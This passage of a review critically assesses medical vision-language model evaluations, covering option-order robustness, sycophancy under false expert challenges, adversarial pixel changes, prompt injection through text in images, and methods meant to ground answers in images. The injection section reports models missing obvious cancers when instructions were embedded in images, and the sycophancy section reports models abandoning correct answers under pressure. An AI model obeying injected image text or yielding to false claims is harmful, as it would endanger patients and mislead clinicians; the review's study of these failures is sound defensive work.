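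In a sixth test, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers read the explanations and found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image.

Gu and colleagues combine the first five tests into a robustness score

R = 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅)/5

where each f measures fragility in one test. This score has a serious flaw. A model that guessed at random would have the same accuracy in every test, so all its f values would be about zero and it would get a nearly perfect score. By contrast, f₁ penalizes a model for losing accuracy when the images are removed, which is exactly what a model that relies on them should do. Applying the formula to the published tables gives GPT-4o 0.95 and GPT-5 0.83, although GPT-4o was much less accurate with the images.

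All six models have successors, so the results may be out of date. In a public rerun, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 out of 100, compared with 69 for the best earlier model. Newer models have evidently improved, but one overall score doesn't show whether each weakness has shrunk.

### The same options in ten orders

*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence on how the order of options affects answers, and it tests newer models. The benchmark contains 436 pathology teaching cases, with a median of five microscope images each, and 800 cases from published atlases. For each case, the model chooses among ten diagnoses. The researchers ask every question ten times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position. These rotations cover only a few of the millions of possible orders, but they are enough to detect a preference for certain positions.

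The four proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna, averaged between 57.3 and 78.3 percent on the teaching cases. When a case counted only if the model got it right in all ten orders, their scores fell to between 31.9 and 61.7 percent. On the atlas cases, their scores fell from between 46.6 and 68.5 percent to between 24.1 and 49.1 percent. The best of 28 open models fell from 50.6 to 17.9 percent on the teaching cases.

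The strict score is not an error rate, because a case with nine right answers out of ten counts as a failure. The two scores together are more informative. Let v be the average accuracy and s the share of cases that are right in all ten orders. On the remaining cases, the model is right in

(v − s) / (1 − s)

of the orders. The last column below applies this formula to the published scores for the teaching cases.

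| Model | Average over ten orders (v) | Right in all ten (s) | Average on the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.3% | 31.9% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6% | 17.9% | 40% |
| Patho-R1-7B (pathology) | 36.2% | 7.1% | 31% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 33.6% | 5.7% | 30% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 21.5% | 2.5% | 19% |

GPT-5.6-luna therefore had a reliable answer for about a third of the cases. On the other two thirds, it was right in 37 percent of the orders on average, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. It had some useful information about many of these cases, but not enough to choose one diagnosis consistently. Many wrong answers were also close to the correct diagnosis. When the options included a disease that pathologists commonly confuse with the right one, the proprietary models chose it in 33.2 to 45.1 percent of their wrong answers.

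Testing whether an answer depends on the order of the options doesn't show how much it depends on the image. *CaseScope* examined this with two other tests. The first gave the open models only the most magnified image of each teaching case, which changed their strict scores by between −7.1 and +2.1 points. The second removed the single line that named the organ or body part, which lowered the strict scores of 25 of the 28 models, by up to 9.4 points. On atlas cases with at least three images, the additional images mattered about as much as that line.

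In the other test, models judged whether statements about the tissue were true. The proprietary models were right 63.7 to 83.0 percent of the time from the text alone and 83.2 to 93.2 percent with the images. The images raised the open models' accuracy by a median of only 3.4 percentage points, and MedGemma 1.5's by 0.6. The statements were based on the diagnosis, not on marks on the images, so a statement could be true of the disease in general but hard to see in these images.

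### When the user is wrong

Users also often give a model a wrong hint by accident. Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, March 2026) tested six open models for this on 1,151 questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA.

After a model had answered correctly, the researchers contradicted it in three separate conversations. One message cited a senior radiologist who disagreed, another a panel of five radiologists, and the third the latest professional guidelines. Each suggested a false answer. The researchers then calculated

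CCS = (sum of c over all cases where the model gave way) / (number of challenges)

where c is the probability that the model gave to its original answer, or to the first word of a longer one. A model that abandons an answer it was sure of gets a worse score than one that abandons a guess.

They estimated the tendency to invent findings without checking any findings. Each model received a slightly blurred and a heavily blurred copy of the image. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the raw scores that it gave to the possible next words for the two copies, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The measure, L-VASE, is the entropy

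H(softmax(1.5 ℓ₁ − 0.5 ℓ₂))

averaged over the words of the answer and five attempts. It is low when the model strongly favours a few words after this correction for what it would have written with hardly any image. A low value is supposed to mean that the model invents little, but a model that is confidently wrong can also have one.

The table shows the results on VQA-RAD.

| Model | L-VASE | Average confidence | Answers kept under pressure | CCS |
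|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.309 | 0.914 | 0% | 0.915 |
| MedGemma | 0.492 | 0.943 | 2.7% | 0.918 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.626 | 0.786 | 13.9% | 0.675 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.663 | 0.602 | 5.0% | 0.575 |
| IDEFICS2 | 0.711 | 0.833 | 30.3% | 0.554 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.944 | 0.755 | 0.6% | 0.751 |

Qwen3-VL and MedGemma had the lowest L-VASE and nearly always changed their answers under pressure. IDEFICS2 kept its answers most often but had a higher L-VASE than any of the three medical models. Aranya and Desai conclude that being grounded in the image trades off against resisting pressure. They suggest that training models to follow users' instructions may cause this trade-off, but they did not test this.

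Six models are too few to establish such a trade-off. Averaged over the three datasets, the rank correlation between L-VASE and CCS was −0.49, and with six models it would have to be stronger than about −0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers get a significant result (−0.53, p = 0.023) by treating the 18 model-dataset pairs as separate data points. But the three results from each model are not independent, so this calculation overstates the evidence.

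CCS and L-VASE are also both related to a model's confidence. Four of the six models almost always gave way, and for them CCS is little more than their average confidence, as the table shows. L-VASE tends to be low for confident models. The two measures could therefore be correlated even if inventing findings had nothing to do with giving way. Comparing L-VASE with the share of answers kept avoids part of this problem. On VQA-RAD that rank correlation is only 0.37, and LLaVA-1.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the worst L-VASE and still gave way almost every time.

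The more reliable finding is that five of the six models kept fewer than 15 percent of their correct answers on VQA-RAD. This is a serious weakness if a doctor wants a second opinion, because a model that adopts the doctor's mistake can't help the doctor catch it. The result may not apply to larger models, since all six had about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Aranya and Desai point out that keeping every answer wouldn't be ideal either, because a model should correct itself when the user is right. Their test challenged only correct answers, so it can't measure whether a model does this. Challenging wrong answers with correct hints as well would distinguish a model that looks at the image again from one that agrees with whatever the user says.

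### Why small changes to pixels can matter

Someone who wants a model to give a wrong answer can choose the change to an image that does the most damage. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too faint for a person to notice.

The first step of the encoder explains why faint changes can have large effects. Each number in a patch's vector is a weighted sum of the 588 pixel values in a 14-pixel patch. If the pixel values change by small amounts δₖ, the sum changes by

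Σₖ eₖ δₖ

where the eₖ are the encoder's learned weights. Suppose that every weight is either 1 or −1 and that every pixel value changes by one step of brightness out of 256. With random noise, about half of the contributions cancel the other half, and the sum typically changes by √588, or about 24. If every change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the sum changes by 588. Both images look the same to a person, but the second change is 24 times as large inside the encoder.

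The later layers are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly the same additive way. The altered vectors then pass through the bridging module, and the language model may receive visual tokens that resemble those of a different finding. It can't check these tokens against the original pixels because it has no access to them.

This is also why tests with random noise, such as those by Cheng and colleagues, can't show that a model is safe from deliberate changes. Random noise almost never lines up with the model's weights, so a model can handle thousands of noisy scans well and still fail on one that somebody altered on purpose.

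### Text inside an image

Medical images often contain legitimate text, such as a patient's name, a measurement or a letter marking the left side, and a model needs to read some of it. Readable text in an image can influence the answer much as typed words do, because the language model processes visual tokens and typed words in the same sequence. The model has learned to follow instructions in that sequence, and nothing in the basic design reliably separates the user's request from words in the picture. It may therefore follow an instruction in the image instead of the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection, a term that also covers unwanted instructions in ordinary text.

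*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm such attacks can do. It used 18 images of confirmed cancers, taken from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs. All the tumours were easy to see. The table shows how often four models from 2024 failed to report them, with and without an injected instruction in the image or the accompanying text.

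| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The increase was statistically significant for every model. The average increase ranged from about 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 for microscope slides, among the image types for which the researchers report an average. These differences are uncertain because the study used only three images of each type. All the images showed cancer, so the study didn't test whether an injection can also make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

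Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences. The first added an instruction to answer ethically. The second used another copy of the same model as a supervisor, which searched the image for malicious content and could replace the first answer. The third combined the two. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the share of successful attacks from 64.8 to 27.8 percent.

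This kind of supervisor may have helped so little because it receives the same image and has the same weaknesses as the model it supervises. The researchers recommend that people check critical decisions and that developers strengthen the models before regulators approve them. All four models have successors, so the miss rates of the four tested don't describe current systems.

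## Trials of methods meant to tie the text to the image

Researchers have tried to make models rely more on the image by changing how the models generate text, changing how they are trained, or checking their answers afterwards. Most trials report only whether accuracy rose, which can also happen because a model answers "yes" more often or its wording becomes more like a radiologist's. Researchers would need to run an image-swap test with and without the method to find out whether it makes the text depend more on the image. The hard-negative training described earlier was tested this way, and the test gave no good evidence of greater dependence.

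### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding calculates the scores of the possible next words twice, once with the real image and once with a degraded copy, for example one with added noise. The model then chooses its next word by the combined score

(1 + a) · s_real − a · s_degraded

where s_real and s_degraded are a word's raw scores and a sets the strength of the correction. A word gains if its score depends on a clear image. It gains nothing if it scores just as well with the degraded copy, as a word favoured by the language prior would.

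Suppose a model has written "There is" in a report, and the candidates for the next word are "no" (as in "no effusion") and "a" (as in "a small effusion"). The scores in this example are invented.

| Next word | Real image | Degraded image | Combined, a = 0.3 | Combined, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| "a" | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.95 | 4.0 |

Without the correction, the model writes "no". With a = 1, it writes "a" and then reports an effusion. With a = 0.3, "no" still scores slightly higher than "a".

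The correction can make the model's text depend more on the image but be less accurate, because it strengthens whatever the model took from the image, including weak or mistaken evidence. In the earlier example of a faint shadow, the odds of an effusion were 1 to 9 before the film and 3 to 9 after it. If the degraded image leaves the odds at 1 to 9, contrastive decoding with a = 1 counts the shadow twice and raises them to 9 to 9. With any larger a, the model reports an effusion, although three in four such patients have none.

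Some newer versions make the correction more selective. In *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that correcting for the whole image can be unreliable in clinical settings, so they focus on one part of the body. *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (2026) covers candidate regions and chooses the one whose covering lowers the answer's probability most. *VGS-Decoding* (2026) scores each word from −1 to 1 by how much its probability depends on the image, and adjusts the word accordingly. These methods estimate how much the text depends on the image in order to correct it, but only a separate test could show whether the finished answers depend more on the image.

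### Which remedies help with which errors

*MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods that act while the model writes its answer, all developed for general models. Its 15,976 questions cover three causes of error: misreading the image, lacking medical knowledge, and failing to consider the patient's history. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-Med 1.5, which now has many successors. VCD is contrastive decoding with a noisy image. PAI increases the attention to visual tokens, and DAMRO corrects biases in how that attention is distributed. DoLa compares word scores from different layers of the language model. OPERA penalizes the model for relying too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and can go back and choose other words.

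| Method | Accuracy, questions about chest X-rays | Share of reported findings that were invented | Share of real findings reported | Knowledge errors (0 to 5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 19.7% | 13.3% | 1.76 |
| VCD | 67.2% | 21.1% | 14.0% | 1.79 |
| DoLa | 71.4% | 23.9% | 6.3% | 1.63 |
| OPERA | 74.2% | 21.0% | 19.1% | 1.58 |
| PAI | 73.1% | 24.1% | 7.8% | 1.61 |
| DAMRO | 65.4% | 18.3% | 14.9% | 1.76 |

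Chang and colleagues conclude that methods which strengthen visual grounding improve performance on image questions more consistently. PAI fits this conclusion, but OPERA, which was not designed to strengthen the image's influence, did slightly better on chest X-rays. Plain contrastive decoding was designed to strengthen that influence, yet it slightly lowered accuracy. A gain on image questions is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the images more.

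Success on short questions also didn't carry over to reports. With PAI, LLaVA-Med 1.5 reported fewer of the real findings, and a larger share of what it reported was invented. OPERA increased the share of real findings reported but also slightly increased the invented share.

The methods helped less with missing knowledge. Only OPERA consistently improved accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions of this kind. For open questions, the changes in the table are small compared with the variation between answers (standard deviation of about 1).

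Questions involving patient history were the hardest for these methods. In one, the model must judge whether an opacity on the film is likely to be related to the patient's history of pneumonia. All seven methods lowered the original LLaVA-Med's accuracy on such questions, while OPERA, PAI and DoLa slightly improved version 1.5's. Giving the image more weight can't be expected to help when part of the answer is in the patient's history.

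*MedHEval* assigns its three causes to the questions, not to the errors the models made. If a model gets a knowledge question wrong because it misread the film, *MedHEval* still counts the error as a lack of knowledge. GPT-4 wrote many of the questions from reports, so some may contain clues like those in ReXVQA. The benchmark measures accuracy and agreement with reference texts, but not whether answers change with the image.

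### Med-VCD

In *Med-VCD*, Mahdavi, Khodakaramimaghsoud and colleagues (2025) tried to make contrastive decoding faster and more accurate. Their method keeps 80 percent of the tokens in the sequence, favouring those linked to the image, and reduces attention to tokens that attract too much of it. To get the second set of scores, it hides half of the visual tokens and sends the result straight to the language model's final step, skipping the layers in between. Those layers do most of the computation for predicting text, so skipping them may give a poor estimate of the language prior.

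On *MedHEval*'s chest X-ray questions, Med-VCD reportedly raised LLaVA-Med 1.5's accuracy from 68.4 to 76.6 percent. In the reports the model wrote, the share of invented findings fell from 19.7 to 17.1 percent, and the share of real findings it included rose from 13.3 to 20.4 percent. For the original LLaVA-Med, the full method reduced the share of invented findings from 20.9 to 15.0 percent, but without the contrastive step the share fell only to 17.9 percent. That step therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

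The comparison with other methods is less convincing. The scores for all seven other methods match *MedHEval*'s exactly, so Mahdavi and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests. Their own runs used beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Beam search alone can improve scores considerably, as it did in their tests of LLaVA-Med 1.5 on yes-or-no questions.

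| Images | Unmodified | Beam search only | Med-VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| Chest X-rays, IU-Xray | 75.5% | 76.9% | 90.6% |
| Eye images, Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.0% | 80.9% | 88.7% |

On MIMIC-CXR, beam search alone accounts for most of the gain. On IU-Xray it accounts for very little.

The method also raised Med-Flamingo's accuracy on IU-Xray from 26.7 to 59.2 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent on these questions, so the unmodified model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Much of the gain may come from answering in the right form.

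On the chest X-ray questions, *Med-VCD*'s method took 936 seconds, slightly longer than plain contrastive decoding (904) and nearly twice as long as ordinary decoding (494), although the paper's abstract says it avoids the extra time of a second round of decoding. OPERA was much slower, at 2,643 seconds.

Med-VCD needs no training and improved results on both MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray. IU-Xray comes from Indiana, so the gains aren't limited to one hospital's films. But the study didn't replace or remove images to test whether answers depend more on them with Med-VCD.

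### Using an X-ray classifier as a guide

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, introduced Clinical Contrastive Decoding, which uses no degraded image. Instead, a separate classifier estimates the probability of 14 findings from the film. The method first adds the probable findings to the request and averages the resulting word scores with the original ones. It then adds half of

log [s / (1 − s)]

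to the score of each finding's name, where s is the classifier's probability for that finding. The logarithm can't exceed log 10 in either direction. If the classifier gives effusion a probability of 0.9, the word's score rises by half of log 9, which triples its odds. If the probability is 0.1, the odds fall to a third.

The researchers tested this on MAIRA-2, giving the model a single frontal film. The method raised the RadGraph score in all three collections.

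| Collection | MAIRA-2 | With Clinical Contrastive Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 16.2 | 19.0 |
| IU-Xray | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| CheXpert Plus | 14.3 | 14.9 |

The gain on IU-Xray is encouraging because the classifier was trained on a different dataset, MIMIC-CXR, but the gain on CheXpert Plus is very small. These scores don't show how much the method would add if MAIRA-2 also had the side view and earlier films. On MIMIC-CXR, plain contrastive decoding lowered the RadGraph score slightly, but its F1 on the 14 findings was 15.5, close to the new method's 16.0 and up from the unmodified model's 10.6.

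Zhang and colleagues did not test whether MAIRA-2's reports depend on the image. An ordinary image-swap test would be hard to interpret because the classifier also reads the film, so a report could change with the film even if MAIRA-2 did not use its own visual tokens. Giving the classifier one patient's film and MAIRA-2 another's would show which film the report depends on.

Even accurate written context can make a model's description of a film worse. In tests of LLaVA-Med 1.5, adding the section of the radiologist's report that names earlier films for comparison lowered the model's RaTEScore, which compares medical terms, from 43.9 to 35.1. Adding the reason for the examination raised the F1 for an enlarged heart from 7.5 to 14.4 but lowered the F1 for effusion from 54.2 to 48.4.

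### Changing what the model learns

Training can address the problem more directly, because the next-word loss only weakly rewards a model for using the image. Chang, Wang and Ma (2025), in *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation*, added two terms to that loss:

L = L_words + α L_similarity + β L_attention

Both terms compare the model with UniMed-CLIP, a medical encoder that serves as a teacher. The first is

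L_similarity = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (Tᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

where N is the number of patches, Tᵢⱼ is the similarity between patches i and j in the teacher, and Mᵢⱼ is their similarity inside the language model. If two patches of liver have a similarity of 0.9 in the teacher and 0.4 in the model, the pair adds 0.25 to the sum. Training therefore pushes the model to represent the two patches more alike. The second term penalizes the model for attending to different patches than the teacher does.

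The new terms gave modest gains over ordinary fine-tuning and beam search on MIMIC-CXR reports. The score for findings rose from 25.0 to 25.7 with LLaVA-Med 1.5 and from 27.6 to 29.5 with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. On VQA-RAD, LLaVA-Med 1.5 improved from 37.0 to 39.6 percent on open questions and from 74.4 to 74.8 percent on closed questions. The gain on closed questions is about one more correct answer in the test set.

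Chang and colleagues present attention maps as evidence of better visual grounding, but the second term trains the model to produce such maps. A map that resembles the teacher's shows that this training worked, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the bright areas. The teacher's map comes from its image encoder, which doesn't receive the question, so the map is the same whether a user asks about the liver or the spleen. The researchers did not test whether answers change with the image. Most of their training and test images came from the same collections, so the gains may not carry over to another hospital.

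Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their method, VALOR, has LLaVA-Med 1.5 write several reports for each film. In the first stage, a report earns a higher reward the more closely it matches the radiologist's. In the second, a frozen medical model also ranks the reports by how well they match the film. Among z reports, the one in position k earns

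r = 1 − (k − 1)/(z − 1)

When four reports are ranked by how well they match the film, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the best report gets 1 even if all four are poor. The total reward gives equal weight to this ranking and the match with the radiologist's text. When the researchers used only the ranking as the reward, training did not converge.

| F1 for findings | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
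|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 40.6 | 50.2 |
| After the first stage (text) | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| After the second stage (text and image) | 57.2 | 63.7 |

About nine tenths of VALOR's gain came in the first stage of training, before the ranking against the X-ray began. The second stage added 1.4 and 1.8 points, though longer training could explain some of that. The study also gives conflicting word-overlap scores on MIMIC-CXR. VALOR's ROUGE-L, for example, is 10.9 in one comparison and 31.5 in another.

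VALOR shows gains on both collections, but the researchers judged visual grounding only by attention maps. Its second stage at least rewards agreement with the film. To test the effect of this reward, they could give the finished model another patient's film and check whether its report changes to match.

*MEDIC-AD* (2026) changes the visual information that a model uses to compare scans over time. The model estimates how likely each image patch is to be abnormal and strengthens or weakens the patch's vector accordingly. These vectors help form anomaly tokens for each scan and difference tokens for the change between two scans. The difference tokens are meant to capture changes such as a growing tumour rather than general changes in the image's appearance.

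Removing the anomaly tokens consistently lowered performance. In one comparison, the model scored 0.655 with both kinds of token and 0.635 with only the difference tokens. The anomaly tokens therefore help with the task, but these results don't measure how much the text depends on either scan. Replacing only the earlier scan would test whether a statement such as "the effusion has shrunk" comes from comparing the two scans.

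### Checking answers after writing

Other methods leave the answer unchanged and estimate whether it is wrong. *VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each question ten times normally and ten times with some visual tokens hidden. The hidden tokens are the 10 percent that get the most attention, and they are hidden only in the half of the layers that attend most to the image. Another program groups the answers by meaning, which gives a distribution P for the normal answers and P′ for the answers with tokens hidden.

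If the two distributions are very similar, the method averages them. Otherwise it calculates 2P − P′, the contrastive decoding formula with a = 1, applied to whole answers. It then converts the result to probabilities with softmax and uses their entropy as the risk score.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers "yes" nine times out of ten. If it does the same with the tokens hidden, the risk score is 0.62. If hiding them reduces "yes" to five times out of ten, the score is 0.45. An answer that doesn't depend on the hidden tokens thus gets a higher risk score. This makes sense for a finding in one small area, but a correct answer such as "this is a CT scan" will also stay the same when a few tokens are hidden.

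On VQA-RAD, VIHD gave a wrong answer from the medical model Hulu-4B a higher risk score than a correct one 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for the next best method. With Lingshu-7B, the lead was much smaller, at 71.6 percent against 69.6 percent. VIHD was also ahead on SLAKE and a third dataset.

The VIHD trial changes the model's visual information and observes the effect on its answers, unlike the trials of new training methods. But its measured outcome is still the detection of errors, as judged by GREEN. VIHD takes 11.6 seconds per question, so using it to check every sentence of a report would be slow.

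Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, detect hallucinations without generating repeated answers. They look for uneven confidence from word to word and for probabilities that hardly depend on the image. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) presents a method that also corrects suspect text. The method improved error detection by an average of 3.9 percentage points across four medical datasets.

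A Stanford companion study to *Mirage* uses a simpler check, comparing cardiac models' answers with and without the image, and reports a mirage rate of zero. But software could also score zero by rejecting every request without an attachment, and the rate doesn't measure whether the models read real images correctly.

Another approach is to look for agreement between several kinds of evidence. Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, give a frozen Qwen2-VL model the film, brightness and texture statistics, a numerical summary of a classifier's heat map, and the radiologist's report. The model must state its evidence, uncertainty and limitations. The published procedure checks the answer's form and disclaimers but has no separate step to measure whether the sources agree.

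Their abstract reports that invented keywords fell from 1.14 to 0.25 per study. The breakdown shows where the reduction came from.

| Information supplied | Invented keywords per study |
|---|---|
| Film only | 1.14 |
| Film and image statistics | 1.11 |
| Film and heat-map summary | 1.01 |
| Film, image statistics and heat-map summary | 0.60 |
| Film and radiologist's report | 0.25 |
| All of these | 0.28 |

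The lowest rate comes from giving the model the radiologist's report, which wouldn't exist yet if the model were drafting it. Adding the other evidence to the report didn't reduce the rate further. The relevant figure for drafting is 0.60, still a large improvement over 1.14. But a model can invent fewer findings by mentioning fewer, and the keyword count doesn't include findings the model missed.

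The study's gain in accuracy is also small. Using the report text alone, a simple classifier distinguished the cases with a score of 0.918, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the image information raised the score to 0.925. On CheXpert, a collection with much less informative text, the classifier scored 0.50 using the text alone and 0.71 using the image statistics. On that collection, the additional evidence did not significantly change the model's stated uncertainty, which was often exactly 0.70 regardless of what the film showed.
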